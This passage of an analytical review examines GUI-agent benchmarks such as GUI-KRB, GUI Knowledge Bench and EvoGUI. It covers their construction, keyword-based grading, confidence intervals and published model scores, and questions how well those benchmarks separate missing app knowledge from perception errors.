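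The rewritten set has since become a benchmark itself. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) uses both versions, and *BiGrounder* (2026) gives detailed results on the rewritten one. A score on the rewritten instructions alone is weak evidence of a model's knowledge, since they are meant to make knowledge unnecessary. Mixing the two versions can also mislead. Savarese and colleagues list both kinds of score in one column, with a mark to tell them apart. GTA1-32B's 72.2 on the rewritten instructions appears there with the 62.9 that ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL scored on the original ones, a gap of more than 9 points. On the original instructions, GTA1-32B scored 65.2, which is only 2.3 points higher than Seed1.5-VL.

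### Confusing elements and inventing them

GUI-HalluBench (2026) sorts errors by what the model points at, not why. *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of error, which it calls confusion and fabricated hallucinations. In a confusion hallucination, the model picks a similar element, such as the table tennis icon when the instruction asks for tennis. In a fabricated hallucination, it gives coordinates for something that isn't there, such as 17 November in a calendar that doesn't show that date.

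The benchmark has 2,000 items, half in English and half in Chinese. About 40% test for confusion, and the score is the share of targets the model locates correctly. The rest ask the model to locate absent elements, and the score is the share it declines to locate.

Models that are better at locating real targets aren't always better at rejecting absent ones. On the English items, GPT-4o located 47.2% of the real targets and rejected 69.4% of the absent ones, while JEDI-7B, a specialised grounding model, located 63.3% but rejected only 43.5%. The task wording may explain part of this, because the benchmark's standard grounding prompt allows only coordinates as output, with no way to report that an element is missing. A model trained to follow that format could give coordinates even when it has detected no such element.

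Either kind of hallucination can be a prior-knowledge error, but neither has to be. An agent might fabricate coordinates for a cart in Pinduoduo because it carried over a convention from other apps. In another of the benchmark's examples, a model looking for the camera app picks the camera icon in a search bar, which starts a search by image. The model may not know what the icon means there, or it may only have matched the shape. The tennis example looks more like a perception error.

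Zhang and colleagues trace both kinds to poor parsing, where parsing means listing the icons and text on a screen with their positions and functions. Models that parse better tend to hallucinate less, but this could be because generally stronger models are better at both. There are also exceptions. GPT-4o averaged 20.2% on parsing, against 38.4% for CogAgent-9B, a model trained on interfaces, but it scored 57.2% on the hallucination items, against 40.4% for CogAgent-9B.

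When Zhang and colleagues asked four models to parse the screen before answering, their hallucination scores rose by only 1.5 to 2.6 points. Further training raised the scores of two models by about 6 and 7 points, but that training included 10,000 interfaces labelled for the same kinds of hallucination, so these gains may not have come from better parsing.

The parsing measure closest to prior knowledge is how well the model describes what each element does. It correlated less strongly with the hallucination scores than the measures of finding elements did. This is only weak evidence that missing knowledge plays a small part in these errors, because the measure covers only elements that the model located correctly. For GPT-4o, those were about a tenth of the elements on the English screens.

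### Whether to ask about particular apps

Benchmark designers disagree about whether to include questions that depend on knowledge of one app. The MPR-GUI guidelines exclude them, while GUI-KRB and GUI Knowledge Bench include them deliberately.

The exclusion fits the purpose of *MPR-GUI*, which compares models on eight separate skills, using matched screenshots in six languages, to find out which skills models fail at and how much the language matters. Both comparisons would be harder to interpret if answers depended on knowledge of particular apps. If most of what people have written about the travel app is in English, a model might do worse on the Thai version because it knows less about that version rather than because it reads Thai badly.

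Xie and colleagues want the opposite because an agent has to decide what a control does before pressing it, and their question about a single screenshot puts the model in the same position. Users will also send agents into apps with unusual designs. On a test without app-specific questions, a model that knows where to find Booking.com's currency setting could score the same as one that doesn't.

The exclusion rule doesn't remove all prior knowledge from *MPR-GUI*. One of the benchmark's eight skills, classified as perception, is understanding what a control does. The rule can still allow questions that depend on widespread conventions, such as the gear icon for settings.

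Scores on that skill also show that a model can have knowledge and fail to use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 85.0% of the questions correctly in English, 54.0% in Russian and 53.4% in Japanese. The screens match across languages, so the controls do the same things, and the model evidently knew what many of them did. It may have misread the labels or failed to connect what it knew to a question in Japanese. It scored 81.6% in Thai, so a shortage of training text in Russian and Japanese can't be the whole explanation. Supplying the relevant fact in Japanese might correct many of the wrong answers, which would make the errors look like gaps in knowledge. Asking about the same Japanese screenshot in English would help distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to use it.

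Excluding questions that need app-specific knowledge makes a benchmark much worse at finding wrong beliefs. An app that breaks a convention is by definition a special case, so the rule tends to remove questions about exceptions and keep those where the convention holds. A model that applied the usual conventions everywhere could score very well on the remaining questions and still wrongly expect Pinduoduo to have a cart. Designers could instead keep both kinds of question, label the ones that need app-specific knowledge, and report their scores separately.

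## GUI-KRB: asking what a button does before and after it is pressed

In GUI-KRB, a model has to explain in a sentence or two what one marked element on a phone screen does. It answers twice, first seeing only the screen before the element was touched, then also seeing the screen that followed. A model unfamiliar with an icon can only guess what it does until it sees the second screen. The gap between the two error rates should therefore give some idea of how many errors come from wrong or missing knowledge.

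Xie and colleagues introduced GUI-KRB in the same paper as their phone agent, GUI-explorer. The agent explores apps in advance and keeps notes on what the buttons do. The benchmark served partly to test whether those notes help.

### From 7,000 steps to 500 questions

The team started with records of more than 300 task runs in mobile apps, totaling over 7,000 steps. Each step is a state transition: a screen, an action on it and the screen that follows. The team kept 500 of these transitions, from 43 apps in 8 categories.

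The samples come from task runs, so each one concerns an element that somebody needed for a task. This keeps the test close to an agent's work, but it also leaves out the buttons that nobody needed, which may include many whose function is hardest to guess.

A sample has five parts: the screenshots before and after the action, the accessibility tree, a description of the broader task, an explanation of what the element does, and a list of keywords for grading answers. The model never receives the explanation or the keywords.

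### The same question with and without the outcome

In the single-screenshot version, which Xie and colleagues call the prior knowledge task, software draws a numbered tag on the element. The model receives the tagged screenshot, the number, the task description and the element's attributes. It must describe the element's general function and leave out details that apply to only one user. In the prompt's example, it is acceptable to say that a search button starts a search and displays the matching results, but too specific to say that it shows David's saved recipes.

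The before-and-after version, or dynamic comprehension task, adds the second screenshot and the action taken, such as a tap or a long press. The rest of the prompt is nearly identical, but it omits the instruction to infer the function from the current screen.

Because the element is already tagged, the question doesn't test grounding. The task description also makes the question easier, because a model can use it to guess what the element does. For example, if the tag is on an unfamiliar icon in a music app and the task is to find out the name of the song playing in a café, a model could work out from the task alone that the icon probably starts song recognition. In real use, an agent would have the same task but no tag, and it might tap the magnifying glass instead, even though it could have described the tagged icon correctly. GUI-KRB's error rates may therefore understate how often a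 model would go wrong when it has to choose among all the elements on a screen. The attributes can also contain a text label that reveals the element's function.

### Marking answers by keyword

An answer counts as correct if it contains at least 50% of the sample's keywords. This rule takes little compute, scores answers consistently, and avoids the bias that can arise when one model grades another. But it only checks for words, and the same few words can appear in both right and wrong explanations.

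In an invented sample, pressing the marked icon makes a music app identify the song playing nearby. The sample has four keywords, "recognise", "identify", "song" and "audio", so an answer needs two of them.

| Invented answer | Keywords it contains | Verdict under the rule | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts listening and tries to recognise the song | recognise, song | Correct | Yes |
| Lets the user identify a song by typing its title | identify, song | Correct | No |
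| Names the track playing nearby | none | Wrong | Yes |
| Opens the microphone to record audio | audio | Wrong | No |

The second answer passes although it describes an ordinary text search, and a vague answer such as "something to do with song audio" would also pass. The third answer fails although it is a good description.

The keyword lists include synonyms and related terms so that more valid wordings will pass. How well this works depends on how the program counts them. If "track" and "music" were added to the four keywords as separate entries, an answer would need three of the six, and the first answer in the table would fail with two. If the program treated "song", "track" and "music" as one keyword, the added words could help an answer pass but wouldn't make one fail. Word endings also matter, since a program that looks for the exact string "identify" won't find it in "identifies".

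If the grading rule passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones, the error count can be nearly correct even though the list of errors is not. Suppose a model gets 88 of the 500 questions wrong, and the rule passes a fifth of those wrong answers (about 18) and fails 5% of the 412 right answers (about 21). The rule would record 91 errors, which is close to the true number, but nearly a quarter of them would be right answers. This would distort a study of the model's failures, just as mistakes in an answer key do. People could measure how often the rule makes each kind of mistake by grading a random sample of a few hundred answers.

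### The scores from early 2025

Xie and colleagues tested four models. The table gives the percentage of answers marked wrong, with the number out of 500 in brackets.

| Model | Before only | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 22.8 (114) | 19.8 (99) |
| GPT-4o | 18.2 (91) | 13.4 (67) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 16.6 (83) | 14.0 (70) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 (76) | 11.2 (56) |

For each Qwen model, the team chose the strongest version that fitted in the memory of its graphics cards, so the two rows don't compare the models at their best. The Qwen2-VL version had 72 billion parameters, with weights rounded to four bits each, and the Qwen2.5-VL version had only 7 billion. The newer model made 31 fewer errors on the single-screenshot version of the test, despite being about a tenth of the size. Rounding the weights usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so Qwen2-VL's 22.8% may be a little worse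 than the unrounded model's result would have been.

All four models were already ageing when Xie and colleagues presented the work at the ACL conference in July 2025, and they are now several generations old. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models. In April 2026, the results tracker Wizwand still listed only the original results on its pages for the two versions of the test, *Prior Knowledge Evaluation on GUI-KRB* and *Dynamic Comprehension Evaluation on GUI-KRB*. Developers of newer models have used other tests of interface knowledge. The report on *Mobile-Agent-v3.5*, for example, gives scores on GUI Knowledge Bench. The error rates of 15.2% to 22.8% therefore date from early 2025, and it would be a mistake to quote them as the error rates of current models.

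### How precise 500 samples are

Xie and colleagues give no margins of error, but anyone can estimate them from the published rates. If the 500 samples were a random draw from a much larger pool, the usual 95% interval for an error rate $p$ would be

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{500}}.$$

For Gemini's 15.2%, this gives an interval of about 12.1% to 18.3%, and for Qwen2-VL's 22.8%, about 19.1% to 26.5%. The intervals for GPT-4o (14.8% to 21.6%) and Qwen2.5-VL (13.3% to 19.9%) both overlap heavily with Gemini's. The data support the conclusion that Qwen2-VL did worse than Gemini, but they don't establish the order of Gemini, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. Gemini's lead over GPT-4o is 15 questions, or 3 percentage points. With two separate sets of 500 questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 4 points. Both models answered the same questions here, so comparing them question by question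 would be more precise, but that would require their individual answers.

The true intervals are wider because, as with MUIAnno's screens, samples from the same app aren't independent. Statisticians often estimate the effect with the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of samples per app and $\rho$ measures how much more alike the results are within an app than between apps. At $\rho = 0$ the samples are independent, and at $\rho = 1$ every sample from an app gives the same result. The value for GUI-KRB is unknown. With $m$ at 11.6 and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the factor is about 2.1, so the 500 samples would carry about as much information as 240 independent ones. The interval for Gemini would widen to roughly 10.7% to 19.7%, and the one for Qwen2-VL to 17.5% to 28.1%. If some apps supplied many more samples than others, the widening would be greater still.

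Someone with the individual results could avoid guessing $\rho$ by drawing 43 apps at random, with repeats allowed, calculating the error rate over those apps' samples, and repeating this a few thousand times to see how much the rate varies. Neither method would correct for mistakes in the keyword marking, and neither would adding more samples.

### Most of the error remains

Seeing the outcome helped every model, but not by much. GPT-4o made 24 fewer errors, Gemini 20, Qwen2-VL 15 and Qwen2.5-VL 13. Each model still made 74% to 87% as many errors as it did without seeing the outcome.

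This is hard to reconcile with the name "prior knowledge error rate". If most errors in the first column came from not knowing what an element does, showing the model a screenshot of the result should have removed most of them. A model doesn't need to know in advance what the icon in the music app does if the next screen shows a pulsing microphone and the word "Listening". Xie and colleagues still say the first column measures gaps in prior knowledge. They attribute GPT-4o's errors mainly to misread components and outdated ideas of the interface, but publish no breakdown of the errors to support that.

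Some of the remaining errors probably come from the marking, since a keyword list that rejects a good description will often reject it in both versions. Others may come from misreading either screenshot. In the second version, a model may also simply describe what it sees. If the next screen shows the title and singer of a particular song, the model may write that the icon displays that song's details, which is true of this one press but too specific for the keywords. Xie and colleagues suggest that models also make errors because they have limited ability to reason about what an action changed.

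The second screenshot may also fail to supply the missing knowledge, because the outcome isn't always visible. A tap on "Save" may only change the shade of a small icon, or the next screen may still be loading. Such a screenshot won't help a model that doesn't know the app, so for these samples the second version still partly tests prior knowledge.

The errors that disappeared aren't all knowledge errors either. A model might know what a song-recognition icon does but mistake the small drawing for a settings symbol. The large word "Listening" on the next screen would correct the mistake and remove a perception error from the count. The difference between the columns is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of prior-knowledge errors.

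The totals also don't show how many answers changed. GPT-4o's errors may have fallen from 91 to 67 because it corrected 24 and made no new ones. It may also have corrected 44 and made 20 new ones, leaving only 47 of the original errors. In the second case, missing knowledge could explain many more of the original errors. The number of changed answers also affects how far the improvements can be trusted. If Qwen2.5-VL corrected 33 answers and got 20 new ones wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

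Item-level results would settle this. A researcher could check how many of the answers that were wrong before the press and correct after it described a function the icon has in another app or had in an older version. Answers marked wrong both times would need a different check, starting with whether they were really wrong. But the paper gives only totals. A public copy of the project's code page, archived in April 2026, offers Xie and colleagues' mined notes for download but doesn't list the GUI-KRB answers.

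### How GUI-explorer learns what buttons do

The paper's strongest evidence that missing knowledge matters comes from giving a model some of that knowledge, which GUI-explorer collects without human help.

The agent first needs tasks to try in an unfamiliar app. Every Android app includes a file that declares its main screens, with names such as "PaymentActivity". GUI-explorer gives a model these names and the current screenshot, and the model proposes up to ten tasks. The names help keep it from proposing tasks for features that the app doesn't have. In an app like Pinduoduo, for example, if the list had no cart screen, the model would be less likely to propose adding items to a cart.

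The agent then works on a task for up to 30 steps. Wherever it stops, it gets a new set of tasks, and this repeats to a depth of five. When it finishes one branch, it returns to the earlier state and tries the next. Going deep first saves time because the first follow-up task can start where the previous task stopped, without a reset.

Every step of this exploration produces a state transition, and a model turns it into a note. Xie and colleagues write this as

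$$F_{\text{extract}}: (o_i, a_i, o_{i+1}) \rightarrow \{k_i : v_i\}.$$

Here $o_i$ and $o_{i+1}$ are the screens before and after the action $a_i$. The key $k_i$ is a small picture of the element that the agent used, and $v_i$ is a sentence about what the element does, for example that it opens the search history. The note can be useful even if the task fails, because an agent that taps the wrong icon while looking for the currency setting still learns what that icon does. Before this step, the program compares the two screens with a perceptual hash and discards the transition if they are nearly identical, because the action probably had no effect.

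When a new note arrives, the program compares it with the old ones. An embedding model, written $\mathrm{Emb}$, turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists is close to 1 when the items are similar. The program merges two notes if

$$\cos(\mathrm{Emb}(k_{\text{new}}), \mathrm{Emb}(k_{\text{old}})) \ge \delta_k \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\mathrm{Emb}(v_{\text{new}}), \mathrm{Emb}(v_{\text{old}})) \le \delta_v,$$

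where $\delta_k$ and $\delta_v$ are thresholds that the researchers choose. In words, the pictures look alike but the sentences differ. The merged note keeps the old picture and both sentences. If the globe in the travel app opens the currency panel and a similar globe in another app opens a map, one note may end up listing both functions.

The exploration produced just over 1,300 notes from 46 apps, or about 28 per app. That isn't many for a large app, and it is far fewer than the 100,000 or so task runs per app that ten branches and five levels would allow in theory. Either the agent stopped far short of that number, or most of its runs found little new.

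### Whether the notes are right

GPT-4o wrote the notes with the same prompt used in the before-and-after version of GUI-KRB, so Xie and colleagues use its 86.6% accuracy on that version to estimate how reliable the notes are. By that estimate, about 175 of the 1,300 notes are wrong. The real number could be lower if many of GPT-4o's recorded errors were due only to how it worded its answers. It could also be higher, because the notes describe transitions from an agent's exploration, which were not curated as the benchmark's were.

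*UI-KOBE* (2026), a later system that maps apps by exploring them, had a related problem. One model planned an action in words and another carried it out, but the second sometimes tapped a neighbouring element instead. The system then recorded the resulting screen as the effect of the planned action. These false records were hard to remove because each part looked plausible.

GUI-explorer is probably less exposed to this fault, since it stores a picture of the element involved in the action and picks elements by number. Its filter wouldn't catch every false note, though. If an advert happened to open just after the agent tapped the globe, the screen would have changed, and the filter might let through a note that globes open adverts.

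### From 114 errors to 34

For GUI-KRB, Xie and colleagues combined the notes with Qwen2-VL, which they chose because it had performed worst on its own. The program finds notes whose pictures resemble that of the marked element and adds their sentences to the prompt as the functions of similar elements. They prompt the model to prioritize the current screen and the task, and to use the notes as a check rather than copy them.

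In the full system, the model also ranks the notes by how useful they are for the task before it answers, comparing two at a time. This matters when similar icons have different functions. If the task is to see prices in yen, a note about currency settings should come before one about maps. When GUI-explorer carried out whole tasks, ranking took about 28 of the 66 seconds per step.

| Setup | Before only | Before and after |
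|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL alone | 22.8 (114) | 19.8 (99) |
| With unsorted notes | 9.8 (49) | 6.8 (34) |
| With sorted notes | 6.8 (34) | 6.4 (32) |

The notes cut the error rate on the single-screenshot version from 22.8% to 6.8%, a drop of 16.0 percentage points, which the paper mislabels as a 16.0% reduction. The number of errors fell by 70%, from 114 to 34. This drop is far too large to be chance, even with a generous allowance for similar results within apps. Adding unsorted notes removed 65 errors, and sorting them removed another 15.

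Showing Qwen2-VL the next screen reduced its errors by a net 15, while giving it the notes reduced them by 80. These figures are very far apart if both estimate how many of the 114 errors came from missing knowledge. Qwen2-VL may be poor at comparing two screenshots, and so have failed to learn from the next screen what it could easily learn from the notes. In that case, the higher figure would be closer to the truth.

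The keyword rule offers another explanation. Qwen2-VL might describe the icon in the invented music app as one that "names the track playing nearby", and fail. GUI-explorer then retrieves a note that tapping a similar icon starts audio recognition to identify a song. The model uses some of these words and passes, although its first description was also correct. Like the notes, the benchmark's hidden explanations are short descriptions of what an element does after a transition, so the notes may well share many words with the keywords.

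GPT-4o, which wrote the notes, made 67 errors when it could see the outcome, while Qwen2-VL, a weaker model on this test, made 34 with the sorted notes and no outcome. Better knowledge could explain this, since several notes about similar icons might together be more reliable than one look at a pair of screenshots. But several notes also contain more words that might match a keyword, so the result is worth checking.

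Two inexpensive experiments would help show how many of the errors came from missing knowledge. In one, people would grade the 114 original errors and the new answers to the same questions without looking at the keywords. In the other, Qwen2-VL would get notes about unrelated elements, to control for the longer prompt and its examples in the right style. Until someone runs both, the drop is good evidence that notes like these improve a model's score and that missing knowledge caused some of its errors, but it doesn't measure how many.

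The system passed 468 of the 500 samples when given the sorted notes and both screenshots, so at most 32 samples can have keywords that no answer would satisfy. Many more could still have keywords that reject a good answer written in ordinary words.

### Had the agent already visited the test apps?

The meaning of the 6.8% also depends on whether the agent had explored the apps in the test. If it had, it may have been able to consult notes on some of the 500 marked buttons, and the result wouldn't show how well the notes help in an app it has never seen. The test would still be fair to how an agent can be used, since an owner could let it explore an app before giving it any work.

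Xie and colleagues don't say whether the 46 explored apps include any of the 43 in GUI-KRB, but some overlap is likely. The agent explored the apps of two existing benchmarks, AndroidWorld and *SPA-Bench* (2024), which tests phone agents on 340 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The English tasks in *SPA-Bench* use widely installed apps such as Airbnb, Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and WhatsApp, and a team that wanted 43 varied mobile apps would naturally pick many of the same ones. Five of the eight people behind GUI-explorer had also worked on *SPA-Bench*. One of the failures that Xie and colleagues describe, in which a contact's last name should have become "Three", comes from a *SPA-Bench* task.

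In a separate experiment on *SPA-Bench* tasks, notes from the AndroidWorld apps improved the agent's performance about a third as much as notes on the benchmark's own apps. The gain in GUI-KRB could shrink similarly for unexplored apps, although describing a marked button is much simpler than completing a task. Xie and colleagues could check this without running the model again by reporting the 34 remaining errors separately for explored and unexplored apps.

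## Testing knowledge of widgets, actions and procedures separately

GUI-KRB tests only whether a model knows what a marked element does. An agent also has to recognise that a switch is already on, predict what a right-click will open, and notice when a task is finished. GUI Knowledge Bench, by Shi and colleagues, tests eight such abilities separately, with 3,483 questions about 292 applications on Android, iOS, Windows, macOS, Linux and the web.

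The team drew on more than 40,000 screenshots and 400 recorded task runs. Some came from existing datasets and YouTube tutorials, and others came from running UI-TARS agents on OSWorld and a similar set of Mac tasks. For less common actions, the team operated desktop computers by hand and recorded the results.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Interface knowledge covers what a control on a single screen does, what state it is in, and what the layout implies, such as which of two cities is the departure city. People wrote the first questions, and GPT-5 wrote more in the same style. One sample question in GPT-5's instructions asks how to get more controls for aligning objects in a graphics editor. The right answer is to select more than one object, and the wrong options include double-clicking the alignment button. To answer correctly, a model must know or work out that alignment usually involves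 at least two objects.

Interaction knowledge means knowing what actions do. In one type of question, a model receives a screenshot with an action drawn on it and chooses which of four candidate screens comes next. In the travel app, the action might be a tap on the globe, and the candidates might show the currency panel, the unchanged hotel list, the same list in yen and the start page. In other questions, the model receives two consecutive screens and identifies the kind of action that came between them, or it is given the kind of action and has to supply the details, such as where the user clicked or what they typed.

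Tests of procedure knowledge cover whole tasks. In some questions, the model is given a task and the last few screenshots of an attempt, and must answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the task is complete. One example is whether the Freeform app is no longer in a Mac's Dock. In other questions, the model must identify the right order of a task's steps.

These names date from the February 2026 revision. In October 2025, Shi and colleagues called the same three groups interface perception, interaction prediction and instruction understanding. The first group tests both perception and knowledge, so neither name fits all of it. The alignment question requires knowledge, but a question about which slide is selected mostly requires perception, so a wrong answer in this group isn't necessarily a prior-knowledge error.

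### Taking out the pointing and the writing

In the interface questions, a red dot or box marks the relevant part of the screenshot, so a model doesn't have to find it. The model also chooses from fixed options instead of writing a description, which avoids the problems of GUI-KRB's keyword marking. The team removed questions that a model could answer without the screenshot.

The questions about action details separate knowledge from other skills less well, because answering them takes precise vision more than knowledge of the application. For a click, the wrong options are nearby points on the screen. For typing, they are versions of the right text with a typo, a missing part or different capitalization.

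### Scores by sub-task

The table gives percentages of correct answers from the revised version. The question counts are the ones that the published percentages imply.

| Sub-task | Questions | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-Chat | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: state | 218 | 83.03 | 81.19 | 78.90 | 74.77 |
| Interface: function of a control | 422 | 84.12 | 84.36 | 84.12 | 81.52 |
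| Interface: layout | 155 | 88.39 | 87.10 | 88.39 | 82.58 |
| Interaction: effect of an action | 580 | 74.83 | 71.03 | 71.55 | 49.83 |
| Interaction: type of action | 587 | 75.98 | 73.25 | 71.55 | 70.19 |
| Interaction: details of an action | 577 | 45.75 | 46.97 | 43.85 | 43.33 |
| Procedure: is the task complete? | 635 | 69.45 | 67.72 | 68.98 | 70.30 |
| Procedure: order of steps | 309 | 95.47 | 92.56 | 91.26 | 91.56 |
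| All questions | 3,483 | 73.30 | 71.69 | 70.97 | 66.53 |

OpenAI's o3 did best overall, but its scores ranged from 95.47% on the order of steps to 45.75% on action details. Half of the questions are about interaction, the group on which models score lowest, so that group heavily affects the overall score. All four models date from 2025.

Shi and colleagues conclude that models can identify what controls do but struggle to recognise the state of a system. In Safari, for example, models often mistook an update notification for a pop-up that blocked the page. Claude's scores support this conclusion, as they were about 7 points lower on state than on function. For o3 the gap is only 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance with 218 questions.

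When models got the type of action wrong, they tended to answer "click". The team's explanation is that applications differ in whether they require a single, double or right click, and that people try another if the first fails. A model gets only one attempt in a quiz, so its score may understate how well it would do in a running application, at least where a wrong click does no harm.

The high scores on the order of steps probably depend partly on ordinary reasoning. Someone who has never seen the travel app could work out that opening the currency list comes before choosing the yen.

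Anyone comparing a new model with these figures also has to check the version. In the October 2025 version, o3 scored 60.31% on action details, more than 14 points higher than in the revision. Gemini's score on action details fell by 13 points between the two versions, while both models' scores on state, function, layout, type of action and order of steps did not change. The team probably changed the questions or the answer key for the action details sub-task.

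### A higher score in February 2026

GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct, an open model trained to operate interfaces, scored 75.45%, about 2 points above o3. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5*, the report that introduced the model, highlights its score of 64.12% on action details as far better than any other model's.

That comparison with o3's 45.75% isn't valid, because the percentages for GUI-Owl-1.5 fit a different division of the questions, with 406 about the type of action and 758 about its details, instead of 587 and 577. Both divisions total 1,164 questions, so it is safer to combine the two sub-tasks. GUI-Owl-1.5 answered 67.5% of the combined questions correctly, and o3 answered 61.0%.

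On the other 2,319 questions, GUI-Owl-1.5 answered 1,842 correctly and o3 answered 1,843. GUI-Owl-1.5's whole lead therefore comes from the questions that ask a model to identify an action from the screens before and after it. GUI-Owl-1.5 had extensive training in locating things on screens, which would help with those questions, so its lead is weak evidence that it knows more about applications.

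### The wrong app left the Dock

The Dock is the row of app icons on a Mac's screen, and Freeform is Apple's whiteboard app. In the Freeform question, the icon that had disappeared from the Dock belonged to a different app. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered that the task was complete.

The models may have understood the goal, although Shi and colleagues treat this error as a failure to understand it. One possibility is a prior-knowledge error. Icons in the Dock normally have no names beside them, so a model that didn't know what Freeform's icon looks like couldn't tell whether it was still there. A model could also have known the icon but missed it among a dozen small pictures, or noticed that an icon was gone and assumed it was the right one. Asking the models which icon had disappeared, before mentioning Freeform, would help distinguish these explanations.

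Whatever the cause, an agent that made this mistake would stop and report success. Judging completion was generally difficult, since the four models in the table got about three in ten of these questions wrong. Some of the errors may come from the answer key. The team made some of the "not complete" cases by deleting the last screenshot from a successful run. If the screenshot before it already showed the finished result, "yes" would be a reasonable answer but would be marked wrong.

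### Answers without options

Shi and colleagues used interface questions to test how much the fixed answer options help three models. Their percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 519, so they probably used 519 of the 795 interface questions, perhaps those with four options.

They first shuffled the options. GPT-5 had been instructed to write the correct option first, so a model could have benefited if that order had survived. Accuracy barely changed, and the small changes were all increases. For o3, it rose from 85.16% to 85.74%, which is three more correct answers.

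They then removed the options, so that the models had to answer in their own words, and used all three models as judges.

| Model | Original options | Shuffled options | No options, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.16 | 85.74 | 55.11 to 57.23 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.16 | 85.93 | 52.02 to 55.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.19 | 80.73 | 47.01 to 48.55 |

Every model lost about 30 points. Shi's team attributes the drop to the difficulty of recalling and expressing knowledge without options to guide the answer. The drop would then reflect the question format rather than a lack of knowledge. The team also reports that the ranking stays the same, with o3 ahead.

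Alternatively, the options may supply part of the knowledge. A model that can't work out how to get more alignment controls may still pick "Select more than one object" when it is listed as an option. An agent operating a GUI has no such list. It has to work out from the greyed-out controls that it should select a second object, so the score without options is more relevant to agents.

Lucky guesses explain only about 5 points of the 30-point drop, because a model that knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest among four options would score 85%.

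Some questions also make no sense without their options, such as another sample in GPT-5's instructions that asks which of the following statements about a screenshot is correct. Judges may also have rejected reasonable answers that differed from the key. The 30-point drop therefore reflects both the loss of knowledge that the options supplied and questions that became unanswerable, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Removing the questions that depend on their options and grading the remaining answers by hand could show this.

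The stable ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. o3 and GPT-5-Chat had the same score with the original options, so the ranking showed only that both were ahead of Claude. That order would also stay the same if the options helped every model about equally.

These results can't be compared directly with those from GUI-KRB, because the two tests give a model different information and mark its answers by different rules. They therefore don't show that o3, with over 40% of its free answers marked wrong, knew less than GPT-4o, with 18.2% marked wrong on GUI-KRB.

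### Following a screen as it changes

*EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how actions change a screen. Its 3,000 questions come from records of people using websites in 120 domains. The records already contain the order of the screens and each action, so nobody had to write an answer key. The team only had to inspect candidate pairs of screens and remove those in which the main change was unrelated to the action, such as an advert or a page load.

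There are three tasks of 1,000 questions each:

- In the ordering task, a model puts three, four or five shuffled screenshots back in order, and one misplaced screen makes the answer wrong.
- In the action task, it sees two consecutive screens and decides whether the user clicked, typed or selected an option. For typing and selecting, it also has to give the exact text or option.
- In the next-screen task, it sees one screen and chooses the one that came next from two candidates.

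Guessing succeeds much more often in the third task than in the first, so Yang and colleagues rescale each score before averaging. If $s$ is the model's score on a task and $b$ the score from random choice, the rescaled score is

$$100 \times \frac{s-b}{100-b}.$$

Scores are scaled so that random choice gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the best of 28 model configurations, gets 54.7 for ordering, 59.3 for actions and 67.3 for next screens. Its average across the three, called EvoGain, is 60.4.

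The last three columns of the table give the share of clicks, typing and selections that each model recognised, whether or not it got the text right.

| Model | Ordering | Action and text | Next screen | EvoGain | Clicks | Typing | Selecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 58.3 | 65.4 | 83.6 | 60.4 | 82.0 | 69.6 | 65.4 |
| Seed-2.0-lite | 49.4 | 51.7 | 81.9 | 50.7 | 67.7 | 59.4 | 47.4 |
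| GPT-5.4 | 42.1 | 50.9 | 75.4 | 43.4 | 81.3 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 29.2 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 38.5 | 94.8 | 30.6 | 16.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 16.2 | 49.3 | 63.4 | 25.4 | 96.3 | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.1 | 47.4 | 57.7 | 17.9 | 96.5 | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| Random choice | 8.0 | 15.0 | 49.9 | 0 | | | |

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, recognised 96.5% of clicks but only one of the 78 selections. It mostly answered "click", the same bias Shi's team found. Not every small model does this, since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 recognised 56% of clicks and 49% of typing. Some larger models, such as Qwen3.6-27B, also lean heavily towards clicks.

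The scoring rewards this bias toward clicking. Of the 1,000 actions, 461 are clicks, which need no text, so a program that always answered "click" would score 46.1% on the action task. That is far above the 15% for random choice and almost as high as Qwen3.5-0.8B's score. The program's EvoGain would be about 12 even if it only guessed on the other two tasks. Low EvoGain values can come mostly from a habit of answering "click", so the separate figures for clicks, typing and selecting are more informative.

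Low screenshot resolution explains some of the missed typing. The main test shrinks each screenshot to at most 512 pixels on its longer side, which can make a word in a form hard to read. When Yang and colleagues doubled that limit for eight Qwen models, all eight did better on the action task. The gains on the other tasks were less consistent.

The next-screen task gives better evidence of how well models understand change, especially when the wrong candidate is a later screen from the same visit. Gemini chose correctly 99.7% of the time when the wrong candidate came from another visit, but only 67.9% of the time when it came from at least three steps later in the same visit. GPT-5-mini got 38.7% of these harder questions right, clearly below the 50% expected by chance. It seems to have favored the later screen, perhaps because that screen was closer to the user's goal. In the travel app,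 the equivalent error would be choosing a screen with hotel prices in yen as the result of one tap on the globe.

Some of those answers may be defensible, because the records show which screen came next but don't prove that the other one couldn't be reached in one step. *Learn from Move* (2026) notes that both EvoGUI and GUI Knowledge Bench use recorded transitions. In its own test, LatentGUIWorld, an agent works out what unfamiliar controls do by using them, which is closer to what a person does with a new app.

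### Does training on interfaces add knowledge?

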